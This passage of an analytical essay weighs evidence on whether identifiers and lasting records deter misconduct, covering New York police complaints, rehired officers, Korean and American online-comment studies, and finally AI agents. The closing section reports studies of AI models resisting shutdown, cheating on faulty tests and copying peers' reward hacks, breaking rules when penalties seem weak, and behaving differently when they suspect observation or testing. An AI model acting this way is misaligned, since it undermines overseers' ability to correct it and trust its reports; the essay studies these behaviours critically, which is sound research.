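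In the other case, a woman said that three officers in an unmarked car had pulled up beside her scooter and asked what was in her bags. She had the car's licence plate number, which investigators used to identify all three officers and establish that the car had been at the location for a few minutes. The officers said they did not remember any such encounter and had probably stopped at a nearby shop. The complaint failed even though the officers had been identified, because there was no video and the board could not decide whether the encounter had taken place.

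Body-worn cameras help establish both who the officer was and what happened, so the New York figures are hard to use as evidence about identifiers. The fall from 52% to 22% probably came more from footage of what happened than from better identification. The footage also helps accused officers. In one case, a woman said an officer had pulled her off the steps of her building, but the video showed that he had taken her hand and she had stood up by herself.

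The comparison over time has other weaknesses. The CCRB gained powers to investigate new kinds of misconduct during these years, and these accounted for 15% of fully investigated allegations in 2024. More importantly, it stopped investigating several kinds of complaint from January 2024 because it had too few investigators. According to the CCRB's *Annual Report 2024*, these included complaints only about rudeness, or only about an officer's refusal to give a name or shield number. One would expect the officer to remain unknown or the evidence to be thin in such complaints, so dropping them would make the 2024 figures look better even if investigators had become no more successful. The effect could be substantial, since the board closed 1,440 such complaints that year, compared with 2,551 full investigations.

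Comparing complaints within a single year avoids most of this, because the same investigators handled them under the same rules. The board's director told the city council in November 2025 that investigators had reached a determination in 80.75% of complaints with camera footage and 53.71% of those without (*Testimony of the Civilian Complaint Review Board*, 2025).

But the footage itself probably accounts for only part of the gap of 27 percentage points, because complaints with footage also differ from those without it in other ways. To find a recording, the police need to know roughly when and where the incident happened. One woman could say only that officers had come to her home sometime in a particular month. A complaint like hers is less likely to produce footage, and it would also be hard to resolve for other reasons. Officers who expected trouble may also have left their cameras off.

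The CCRB also stands to benefit from these numbers, because it was asking the council for direct access to police footage and regularly asks for more staff. The president of the main police union accuses it of anti-police bias, which the agency has denied in the past, according to Newsday. An independent audit of a sample of case files would be better evidence. Still, the change is large, and footage seems very likely to help investigators identify officers.

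### The chance of a sanction

For a guilty officer to face a sanction, somebody has to report the incident, investigators have to identify the officer, they have to prove what happened, and the department has to impose a punishment. The chance of a sanction is the product of the chances at each step:

P(sanction) = P(reported) × P(identified) × P(proved) × P(punished)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For example, P(proved) is the chance of proving the case against an officer whom somebody has reported and investigators have identified.

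Suppose people report 20% of incidents, investigators can prove 40% of the cases in which they know the officer, and the department punishes the officer in half of the proven cases. These three numbers are invented for illustration. The identification rates are New York's, 79% before cameras and 88% in 2024.

| Illustrative case | Reported | Identified | Proved | Punished | Chance of a sanction |
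|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 79% | 40% | 50% | 3.2% |
| Better identification | 20% | 88% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Perfect identification | 20% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 4.0% |
| Better identification and more reporting | 30% | 88% | 40% | 50% | 5.3% |
| Better identification but less punishment | 20% | 88% | 40% | 25% | 1.8% |

Raising identification from 79% to 88% raises the chance of a sanction by about 11%, because 88 divided by 79 is 1.11. That percentage holds whatever the other three numbers are, but the absolute gain depends on them, and here it is about 4 more sanctions per 1,000 incidents. Even perfect identification would raise the original chance of a sanction by only 27%, because investigators could already identify most of the officers. An officer deciding whether to hit somebody will hardly notice a change this small.

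The gain would be much larger where few officers are identifiable. If officers wear identical helmets, the chance of identifying one might be 10%, and raising it to 50% would make a sanction five times as likely. This is probably why arguments over police identification numbers focus on riot units, though riot policing is a small part of police work.

The calculation assumes that a change in one step doesn't affect the others, which may be wrong. If people fail to report incidents because they don't know who the officer was, as some of the German respondents said, then visible numbers would also increase reporting. A 10% rise in reporting together with the 11% rise in identification would raise the chance of a sanction by about 22%. But the extra officers investigators identify may come from less clear cases, where proof is harder. I would guess that the effect on reporting is larger for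 visible numbers, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

In New York, the last step, punishment, also changed greatly without any change in identification. When the CCRB finds that an officer committed misconduct, it recommends a punishment, but the police commissioner decides. According to the CCRB (2026), the police department disciplined 27% of these officers in 2024 and 86% in 2025, excluding cases with the most serious charges. The chance of punishment roughly tripled in a year, which has a far larger effect in the formula than the 11% increase from better identification.

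The main reason was administrative. The law generally requires disciplinary proceedings to begin within 18 months of the incident. In 2024 the department dismissed 890 cases, saying the board's recommendation had arrived too close to this deadline, even though some cases had more than 60 days left. Commissioner Jessica Tisch ended the practice in the second quarter of 2025. The officers in all 890 cases escaped discipline even though investigators had identified them and the board had found misconduct.

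"Discipline" here includes some mild measures, and about a third of the officers disciplined in these less serious cases in 2025 received only training. The board is also still slow, taking an average of 432 days to close a fully investigated case in 2025, according to the CCRB's *Testimony of the Civilian Complaint Review Board* (2026). That leaves less than four months before the limit, even if the person complained on the day of the incident.

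An identification rate for fully investigated cases does not cover the many complaints that never get a full investigation. In 2025 the CCRB closed 5,716 cases and fully investigated 36% of them. It closed another 2,703 as "unable to investigate", about half because it lacked the staff and most of the others because it could not get a statement from the person concerned.

### Officers who move on

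A persistent identifier can help beyond a single incident, because an employer can use it to learn about someone's bad record before giving them a gun.

American policing is a test of this because the country has thousands of separate agencies, and an officer who loses a job at one can apply to another. *The Wandering Officer* (Grunwald and Rappaport, 2020) covers all 98,000 full-time officers who worked for almost 500 Florida agencies over thirty years. In an average year, just under 1,100 working officers, or 3% of all officers in the state, had previously been fired from a police job.

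Officers who had been fired from their last job took a long time to find work, and they tended to move to smaller agencies with less money, in areas with slightly larger communities of colour. The pattern did not hold for officers who had been fired earlier in their careers. One possible explanation is that employers look mainly at the most recent job, so a single job that ends normally is enough for them to overlook an earlier firing.

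The rehired officers were more likely to be fired by their new agencies than either rookies or experienced officers who had never been fired. They were also more likely to receive a complaint for a "moral character violation". Grunwald, quoted by TribLive, said they were about twice as likely to be fired as other officers.

The researchers could not determine exactly why each officer had lost a job, and some firings may have had little to do with misconduct towards the public. Agencies may also watch an officer more closely if they know he or she was fired before, or find a second firing easier to justify. Even if these reasons explain part of the difference, a past firing seems to be useful information for an employer.

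In the Florida study, Grunwald and Rappaport could follow each officer from agency to agency because the state keeps central records of police careers. Despite these lasting records, agencies still hired about a thousand people who had lost earlier police jobs. Grunwald and Rappaport consider several possible explanations, including poor information, a lack of better candidates, and departments not bearing the full consequences of what their officers do. A better database would help only with poor information.

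Tim Loehmann's supervisors in the small Ohio city of Independence thought he could not make good decisions under stress, and they allowed him to resign. About a year later, the Cleveland police hired him without reviewing his personnel file, which contained this information, and he later killed Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old boy. A list of fired officers would not have included Loehmann, because Independence had let him resign.

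An employer can check a person's record and still ignore what it shows. A regional drug task force in Texas hired Tom Coleman as an undercover officer even though a background check had turned up discipline problems and an accusation that he had kidnapped his son in a custody battle. Prosecutors then tried dozens of residents, most of them black, of the town of Tulia on his uncorroborated testimony, and courts gave some of them sentences of many decades. The case collapsed, and the governor pardoned the defendants in 2003.

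### How much would removing the worst officers achieve?

People who favour lasting records often assume that a few officers commit most of the misconduct. Policing researchers commonly estimate that 2% of officers account for half of all known misconduct. If so, a department could get rid of nearly half of its misconduct by replacing those officers.

Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, argue that figures showing a small share of officers account for most complaints are badly misleading. In a city with 1,000 officers and 5 serious complaints, each against a different officer, 0.5% of officers account for all the complaints, but this would be true even if the complaints had fallen on officers at random. Whenever there are few complaints compared with officers, most officers will have none, and a small group will seem to be responsible for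 all of them.

To correct for this, the researchers compared Chicago's real complaints with a simulation that assigned the same number to officers at random. There were 11,283 officers and 2,566 complaints about force over five years, or about one complaint for every four or five officers. The top 2% of officers accounted for 26.2% of the force complaints in the real data and 18.3% in the simulation, so chance alone would have produced most of the apparent concentration.

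Chalfin and Kaplan conclude from this that the top officers are really only 1.6 times as likely as the others to attract a force complaint. They divided the ratio in the real data (17.4) by the ratio in the simulation (11). Their broader point stands, but the result is better read as a measure of how far the real data depart from chance than as the actual risk posed by any officer.

The researchers then asked how well a department could have identified the problem officers in advance. They ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by the force complaints each received during probation, and estimated the effect of replacing the worst 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking. This would have reduced force complaints over the next ten years by only 6%. The reduction rose to 16% when they ranked officers by their first five years of complaints, according to Freethink's *It's not enough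 to remove "bad apples" from police forces*.

The difference between 6% and 16% is probably the best argument here for a persistent identifier. A few early complaints are mostly noise, and a longer record distinguishes bad officers from unlucky ones more reliably. But while the department waits for that record, the public has to put up with the bad officers.

The simulation included only officers who were still with the department in 2017, so it left out anyone Chicago had already forced out, and these may have been the most predictable cases. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since some are unjustified and much misconduct leads to no complaint. Finally, the simulation counted only the complaints avoided by replacing officers, not any avoided because the remaining officers behaved better after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. Chalfin and Kaplan think that systems for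 flagging risky officers should aim mainly at deterrence and accountability.

Another study of Chicago is consistent with them, although a summary by the American Economic Association takes it as support for the view that a few bad officers cause most of the problem. According to the summary, the 1% of officers with the most civilian allegations generated almost five times as many payouts in civil rights lawsuits, and replacing these 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city over $6 million between 2009 and 2014. The savings alone may well justify replacing them. But 1% of officers producing payouts at five times the normal rate would account for only about 5% of all payouts, so replacing them would prevent only about 4%.

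The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to. Excluding the officers with the worst records would do some good at a fairly low cost, but most misconduct would continue.

### Who has to read the record?

A lasting record of misconduct works only if the old employer writes down what happened, even when it would rather let the officer resign quietly. The entry also has to follow the officer to a new city, and the new employer has to look it up and be willing to turn down an applicant it may badly need. The identifier only links the old entry to the new applicant.

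The United States briefly had a national database of misconduct by federal officers, the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which the Department of Justice launched in December 2023. The executive order behind it required federal agencies to contribute records and to use the database when screening applicants. State and local agencies, which employ most American police officers, had no such duty, so the database would have done little about cases like Loehmann's or those of the rehired officers in Florida.

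President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the department shut the database down. The officers' names and employment histories still existed, and a careful employer could still call an applicant's previous agency. But federal agencies no longer had a shared database to check, or an order requiring them to check it.

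## Do people behave better online when their comments can be traced to them?

Websites that changed their rules on anonymity are easier to study than police forces, because comments from before and after the change usually survive. South Korea required people to prove their identity to large websites. The Huffington Post, an American news site, made accounts harder to replace and later attached Facebook names to them. Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, published every commenter's past comments.

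| Change | What other users could see | What the website could find out |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean law, July 2007 | A nickname, as before | Name and national identity number |
| Huffington Post, December 2013 | A username, now harder to replace | The user's Facebook account |
| Huffington Post, June 2014 | Facebook name and picture | The user's Facebook account |
| Naver, March 2020 | A nickname and all past comments | A verified phone number, as before |

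### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea's parliament passed the law in January 2007, after several cases in which anonymous users had exposed people's identities and hounded them. It took effect in July at 35 websites. These were portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 users a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of websites covered rose to 153. These figures come from the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English translation of its 2012 ruling on the law.

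The so-called real-name law did not require websites to show anyone's name. Users typically had a credit-rating agency check their name and resident registration number, the national identity number, and could then comment under a nickname. The website had to keep the verification data until six months after the comment was taken down, which could mean keeping it forever if nobody deleted the comment. The law was supposed to work because commenters would know that the police or a court could find them, even though other readers learned nothing new about them.

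*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, by Cho and Kim, is the largest study of the law. They collected about two million postings, made from 2005 to 2010, from a political forum on a leading portal where people used nicknames, as well as postings from a newspaper's forum that had always displayed real names. Their software searched for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, such as a vulgar nickname for the president. They compared the 60 days before the law took effect with the 60 days after, and made the same comparison for the summer of 2006, when nothing had changed.

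| Share of postings with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 (law takes effect) | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no change) | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 (law takes effect) | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no change) | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by more than a quarter, whereas it had risen slightly the summer before. It did not change on the real-name forum, where the law should have mattered least. Cho and Kim found the clearest change among frequent posters. Among people who posted more than 15 times a month, the share of postings with swearing fell from 2.1% to 1.0%, while among those who posted once it fell only from 19% to 16%. The drop did not grow steadily with posting frequency, since swearing also fell among people who posted three to ten times a month, but not among those who posted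 11 to 15 times.

Swearing on the real-name forum fell by 1.7 percentage points in the summer of 2006, without any new law. That is more than the 1.5-point fall on the nickname forum that Cho and Kim attribute to the law. Swearing on political forums evidently varies this much anyway, which is a reason for caution about the law's effect. Cho and Kim also report that slanderous expressions on the nickname forum fell from 31% to 23% of postings, but their counts imply a rate of about 28% to 30% after the law, which would be a much smaller fall.

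The law may also have changed less than its name suggests. Most large Korean websites already checked identities when people registered, as Cho and Kim mention in a footnote, and existing members did not have to do anything more. For them, the main change was probably the publicity, which reminded them that someone could trace their comments.

Cho and Kim also followed 199 individuals who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law. In the month after it, 32% swore again, compared with 30% of 378 people in the same months of 2006. This comparison gives no sign that the law made many of them stop. They could still have sworn less often, because someone who went from thirty abusive postings to one counts as swearing again.

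In a more detailed version of this analysis, the law appears to have reduced swearing among people who posted once and increased it among heavy posters, the opposite of the pattern in the totals. This is probably an artefact of the statistical model, which splits the 2007 users by how often they posted but compares each group with all the 2006 users. Someone who posts forty times a month has many more chances to swear again than someone who posts once, so heavy posters would look worse with or without a law.

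### Did verification reduce abuse elsewhere?

In *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) examined message boards on another well-known Korean portal. Swearing and slander fell only in replies to posts that were already abusive, not in replies to inoffensive posts or in posts that started a discussion. So the law may have calmed some quarrels without stopping people from starting them.

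People also wrote fewer posts and replies after the law, deleted more of what they had written, and posted from fewer IP addresses. In *인터넷 실명제* (Son and Jeong, 2019), a pair of essays for and against real-name rules, the opponent of the law says the number of people posting fell to about a third. But Cho and Kim found no clear drop in the number of participants on the forum they studied. They also note that Woo and colleagues compared only the ten days before and after the law, so the drop may have been temporary.

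A study of the law by the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). That is a reduction of about 6%. The most widely quoted figure is a reduction of only 0.9%, which mistakes the fall in percentage points for a percentage reduction. It spread in 2012 through a TechCrunch article, which Poynter (2012) quoted. A 6% reduction is still small, and 2007 is a poor baseline because the law was in force for the last five months of that year. The regulator kept surveying the law's effects but never produced decisive evidence that it worked, according to the law professor Hwang (2013), in *제한적 본인확인제 위헌 결정과 인터넷윤리 법제에서의 시사점*.

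A later study found more abuse where websites verified identities. The regulator announced in December 2011 that it would drop the law, and by the general election of April 2012 some news sites had stopped verifying commenters. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) covers 13,219 political comments from 26 news sites during the two-week campaign. On the five sites that still applied the law, 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on the other 21.

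Cho and Kwon treat the sites as if chance had decided which of them complied. That is hard to believe, because each site made its own choice and the complying sites had different commenters. People who left ten or more comments wrote 48% of the comments on the complying sites and 21% on the others. Only five sites complied, so rowdy commenters at one or two of them could also account for the whole difference.

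Still, the study shows that many people will abuse others even after giving a website their name and identity number. Cho and Kwon suggest that verification deters people with a passing interest in a topic and leaves the discussion to those with strong opinions, who think commenting is worth the trouble. Some of them may also feel that they are in the right, and so have less reason to fear being identified than people who insult politicians for fun.

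### The data breach and the court ruling

In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million people, more than half of South Korea's population, from SK Communications, which ran the social network Cyworld and the portal Nate. The data reportedly included names, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords and resident registration numbers, some of them encrypted. Cooper, a privacy lawyer at Covington, wrote that the real-name law had made the breach worse.

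It probably did, but how much is hard to say. Many Korean websites collected identity numbers before 2007, and the regulator did not apply the law to social networks. But the law required large sites with public message boards to keep this data, even if they would have preferred to delete it. Soon after the breach, the government was already planning to drop the rule.

On 23 August 2012, the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the law. A news website and three people who had been unable to comment anonymously had brought the case. The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that verification was a suitable way to pursue it. But they held that the restriction on anonymous speech was out of proportion to a benefit that nobody had demonstrated. According to the court, even the regulator's research gave no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory or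 insulting posts.

The court also doubted that investigators needed the law, because they could already trace many offenders through IP addresses. Offenders can avoid this by using somebody else's computer, but they can also get around verification by using somebody else's name and number. The law also excluded foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no resident registration number, and it drove users to foreign services. Google disabled YouTube uploads and comments for South Korean users rather than verify them, but users could get around this by changing their country setting, according to Global Voices.

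The ruling applied only to private websites. The same court upheld identity checks on public institutions' message boards in *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022).

### The Huffington Post's three sets of rules

Until December 2013, anyone could comment on the Huffington Post under any name and easily open several accounts, and the site had a lot of trolling. It then began requiring new users to authenticate their accounts through Facebook. They could still choose the username that appeared with their comments, so these names were close to durable pseudonyms. In June 2014 the site replaced its own comment system with Facebook's, so comments appeared under the user's Facebook name and picture.

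Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, collected 45 million comments on more than 50,000 articles, beginning in January 2013 and ending in the spring of 2015. They did not measure abuse. They measured *cognitive complexity*, which is meant to capture whether a writer considers several sides of an issue and connects them. Software estimates it by counting kinds of words:

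Complexity = long words + causation + insight + discrepancy + inhibition + tentative + inclusive − exclusive − negations − certainty

Each term is standardised, so it measures how many standard deviations a comment lies above or below the average. Words such as "because" (causation), "believe" (insight), "should" (discrepancy) and "perhaps" (tentative) raise the score, while "absolutely" (certainty) lowers it. The score correlates with human ratings of how well people justify their opinions. But it ignores word order and meaning, so a cruel comment can score well if it contains "because" and enough long words. The words "except" and "not" also lower the score, even though careful writers need them.

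Average complexity across all users rose by about 0.6 after the change of December 2013. This could mean only that trolls had left, so Moore and colleagues looked at the 47,657 users who commented both before and after the change. Their scores jumped by 0.24 when it happened and then rose a little further. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some of the improvement came from a change in who was commenting, though Moore and colleagues think this mattered little.

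The researchers compare the effect of 0.24 with a difference of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. If the ten terms in the score's formula were unrelated, the score would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), so 0.24 would be less than a tenth of the ordinary variation between comments. No reader would notice this in a single comment, though it might matter slightly over millions.

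When the site moved to Facebook comments, complexity fell again, but this is weak evidence that real names make people argue worse. Moore and colleagues could follow only 8,805 users through the switch, because Facebook profiles replaced the old accounts and users could be matched only if they had already been using their Facebook picture on the Huffington Post. Many of them were probably recognisable before June 2014, so becoming recognisable is unlikely to explain why their comments changed.

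Other things changed for these users at the same time. Their comments could now appear on their own Facebook pages, where friends and relatives would see them. Moore and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation, since people may argue with strangers on a news site but chat with friends on Facebook. They cite research by Rossini in which people were 80% less likely to give reasons for their opinions on Facebook than on news sites. If they are right, the difference came from the audience and from how closely the users' online identity was connected to the rest of their lives.

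This study had no comparison site, so anything else that happened in December 2013 or June 2014 could have affected the results. The most worrying possibility is a change in moderation, because The Huffington Post used both human and automated moderators throughout and the researchers do not know whether the moderators' instructions changed. The number of people commenting also fell steeply, and smaller discussions may be calmer whatever names people use.

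### Naver's public comment histories

On 19 March 2020, Naver began letting anyone click on a commenter's partly hidden ID to see their earlier comments, the articles those comments were on, and how many comments they had deleted. Naver announced this only the day before, so users had little time to delete old comments. Users kept their nicknames, and Naver still required a verified mobile phone number to open an account, with a limit of three accounts per number. The change therefore comes close to isolating the effect of attaching a public record to a pseudonym.

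Korean broadcasters post the same news videos on Naver and YouTube, but YouTube offered no such comment history. Researchers collected 1.72 million comments on 3,131 videos that had comments on both platforms. They compared videos from November 2019 to January 2020 with those from April to June 2020. Software classified each comment as positive or not, and the researchers calculated each video's share of positive comments on each platform.

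They then used a method called *difference-in-differences*. Comparing Naver before and after March would mix the effect of the comment histories with everything else that happened in those months. The researchers therefore subtracted the change on YouTube from the change on Naver:

Effect = (Naver after − Naver before) − (YouTube after − YouTube before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of positive comments rose by 30% on Naver and by 5% on YouTube. The 5% is the rise that would have happened anyway, and the rest, about 24% (1.30 divided by 1.05), is attributed to the comment histories. The real estimate was also about 24%, based on a coefficient of 0.241 from a model that uses logarithms. Converting the coefficient exactly gives 27%. Before the change, Naver's comments were about 22% less positive than YouTube's on the same videos, and afterwards they were almost equally positive.

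A polite complaint about the government is negative but civil, so the researchers also used software that detects hate speech. Hate speech on Naver fell by roughly 9% to 28% relative to YouTube, depending on the group attacked.

The method assumes that, without the comment histories, sentiment would have changed by the same proportion on both platforms. This assumption is harder to rely on for the months in question, because Covid-19 spread in early 2020 and South Korea held a parliamentary election on 15 April. Using identical videos helps a good deal, because both audiences were responding to the same reports. The pandemic's effect on sentiment cancels out if both audiences reacted to it in the same way.

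But Naver and YouTube may have had different audiences. If supporters of the winning party were more common on Naver, its comments would have become more cheerful after the election even if commenters' histories had stayed private. A separate election law still required news sites to verify commenters' identities during campaigns, as Son and Jeong describe, which may have affected Naver but not YouTube in early April. Naver had also recently made other changes, limiting how many comments an account could vote on in a day, hiding comment sections until a reader clicked on them, and removing comments from entertainment news.

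One could test the assumption by checking whether sentiment on the two platforms had moved in parallel for a year or more before March 2020. The study's earlier period covers only three months, and its main estimate compares one average before the change with one after it. Leaving out April would also show how much the result depends on the election. Without such checks, we can conclude only that the comment histories probably helped, and the size of the effect, estimated at 24%, remains quite uncertain. Because the estimate is based on comments rather than individual users, it could also reflect abusive users leaving for YouTube as well as users becoming more careful.

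### A lasting record or a legal name?

A lasting record that other users can see seems to improve behavior more than a legal name that only the website knows. The Korean law gave websites users' legal names but changed nothing that other users could see, and the evidence that it reduced abuse is inconsistent. The Huffington Post and Naver made pseudonyms harder to discard or attached a history to them, and comments appear to have improved on both sites. The studies measured different things on different sites, though, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

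Data from Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites, are consistent with it. According to Poynter, Disqus found that people with pseudonyms wrote better comments than fully anonymous people. Only 4% of its commenters used an identity verified through Facebook. However, Disqus offers pseudonyms as part of its product, and people who take the trouble to build up a pseudonym probably already care more about the discussion.

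Legal names look more useful when other people can see them. Santana (2014), as summarised by Moore and colleagues, compared American newspapers that allowed anonymous comments with those that did not, and found that 53% of the anonymous comments and 29% of the named ones were uncivil. In the Korean election study, Cho and Kwon found abuse in 10.7% of comments from people who logged in through a social network, which showed their profile to other readers, and in 17.0% of comments from people who did not. Commenters had chosen how to log in, and the difference was statistically clear only among those who left four to nine comments. Still, the result fits the idea that commenters worry more about what other people will think of them than about a remote chance of prosecution.

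A displayed name and a public history may therefore work in much the same way, by giving commenters a reputation to lose. Naver could show the history without collecting new data about its users, whereas the Korean law required websites to hold millions of identity numbers that hackers could steal.

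## Which of these effects could occur in AI agents?

Online commenters seem to behave better when they have a reputation to lose, and police officers have jobs to lose, but an AI agent may have neither. Its operator can delete it and start an identical copy, and many agents remember nothing from earlier sessions. A bad record would then stay attached to the agent's identifier without changing how the agent behaves.

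This is mainly a problem for deterrence. Investigators can still trace an agent that fears nothing, a shop can exclude it, and a court can fine its operator. Exclusion has a different problem, which is that it is unclear what counts as the same agent.

### Can a sanction deter an agent?

Arbel and colleagues argue for sanctioning AI agents directly, on the grounds that agents already adapt to drawbacks, for example by moving a task to the cloud when the local hardware is slow. To show why the sanction must reach the right agent, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever Betty does. Punishing Anna does not restrain Betty if Betty doesn't care about her sister.

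It is unclear whether copies of an AI agent are like that. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models resisted being shut down more when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. If that holds generally, the threat of deletion will have less effect on an agent with a thousand copies.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested deterrence more directly. Ten agents were placed in a simulated town where they could work, vote, punch or intimidate one another, steal, and set fire to buildings. All ten ran on the same Grok model but had different character profiles. In the first study, every action was signed and kept in a permanent record, but nobody used the record to punish anyone. Runs averaged 8.7 crimes with signatures and 12.3 without. That difference means very little, because there were only three runs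 of each kind and the number of crimes in a run ranged from 0 to 33, so an identifier and a complete audit trail had no detectable effect by themselves.

In a later study, committing a crime raised an agent's Influence, a score that determined its pay, and a proven report of the crime lowered that score. In one version, reports succeeded only some of the time, at rates based on Australian crime statistics. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime.

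| Totals over five runs | Uncertain proof | Proof from the signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Reports proven | 21 of 50 | 36 of 39 |
| Crimes by an agent called Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |

Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the offender's next crime was one game hour (a single turn). Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agent that received them, unlike in human societies.

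But Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and crime also paid. By the researchers' own estimate, an intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence, and a proven report cost it 210. Other agents reported about a third of crimes, so even with certain proof the expected cost was

0.33 × 1.00 × 210 ≈ 69 points

A calculating human would have carried on too.

The fall from 28 to 11 crimes among the other nine agents looks more like deterrence. However, the researchers told agents in that version that a reported crime "is always proven", so the statement may have had more effect than the proof itself. Results also varied widely between runs, and the researchers had designed the record system they were testing.

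Agents can also respond to a sanction that would fall on somebody else. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required large purchases to come from certified suppliers, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the researchers stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied in 34% of trials. When the audit was likely and the fine was larger, it again complied in every trial.

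The company would have paid any fine, so the model seems to have treated its operator's costs as its own. When the researchers worded the rule more neutrally, half of the twelve models complied less when told about the weak penalty. Telling Grok 4.1 Fast about a fine on another company raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Publicity about enforcement may therefore influence agents, at least if it appears in their instructions. An identification rule could even backfire if agents are told that it is weakly enforced.

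*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives less reason to expect punishment to work among agents. In a game where players pay into a common pot, letting them punish one another raised human contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of language-model agents.

### Do observed agents behave better?

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In half the rounds, the researchers told the model that future opponents would see its choice and that the choice would change its public score. In the rest, they told it that the choice was anonymous. Being told the choice was public raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in models trained to reason at length and by 3.9 points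 in ordinary ones. The models never faced a future opponent, so they were responding only to what they were told.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found that telling AI agents about an auditor can increase rule-breaking. They gave coding tasks to 1,260 agents and forbade them to discuss the tasks in a team chat. They told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat, expecting this to reduce forbidden discussion. Instead, 6.3% of agents in those teams posted about their task, compared with 3.2% in the other teams. Most posts pointed out that the task contained a faulty test, so the mention of an auditor may have suggested that somebody would read the complaint.

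The monitored teams cheated on the tasks slightly less than the others, at about 59% compared with 64%, but this comparison was exploratory. Cheating varied far more by model. The two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whether or not the researchers had mentioned an auditor.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a telltale marker in tests. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that manipulating how strongly open models registered a situation as a test changed how safely they behaved, though the direction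 of the change differed between models.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that such awareness can make behaviour in tests a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. It also makes the experiments on observation hard to interpret. An agent that suspects a test may act as if observed even when the researchers promise anonymity, so the true effect of observation could be larger than the measured effect. It could also be smaller if the agent can guess what the researchers hope to see.

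Being observed may also lead an agent to conform instead of behaving well. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), agents in debates often moved publicly towards the position of a participant with power over them. Off the record, they gave different answers and sometimes cited career risk or access to funding as the reason.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Other agents also learn from a record of what an agent did and what happened to it afterwards. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents received programming problems with one incorrect test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to explain the problem if they could not finish.

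When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared file contained a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Several other models behaved similarly, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and also learn a working method from it. The second explanation better explains why agents copied rejected cheats. If it is right, removing the code from the shared file might help more than identifying the agent that wrote it.

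Another experiment comes closer to naming and punishing an officer. Vaid wrote below the accepted cheat that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate, K2, had been penalised. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, which is still very high. Vaid introduced the new verdict and the punishment together, so the punishment may have contributed nothing to the fall.

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. Tracing cheating to its source could therefore help if it lets somebody isolate that agent or warn its neighbours early.

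The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes what looks like the same kind of spread in a real incident, where OpenAI agents exchanged exploits on a message board. But the agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence.

In these experiments, researchers told agents about observers, scores and penalties during tasks that ended within minutes or a few simulated days. None of the experiments tested agents in real deployment that kept the same public identifier for months and dealt with shops and other strangers who could look up their past. We therefore cannot conclude from them whether such an identifier would reduce harm.

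### Records for investigators

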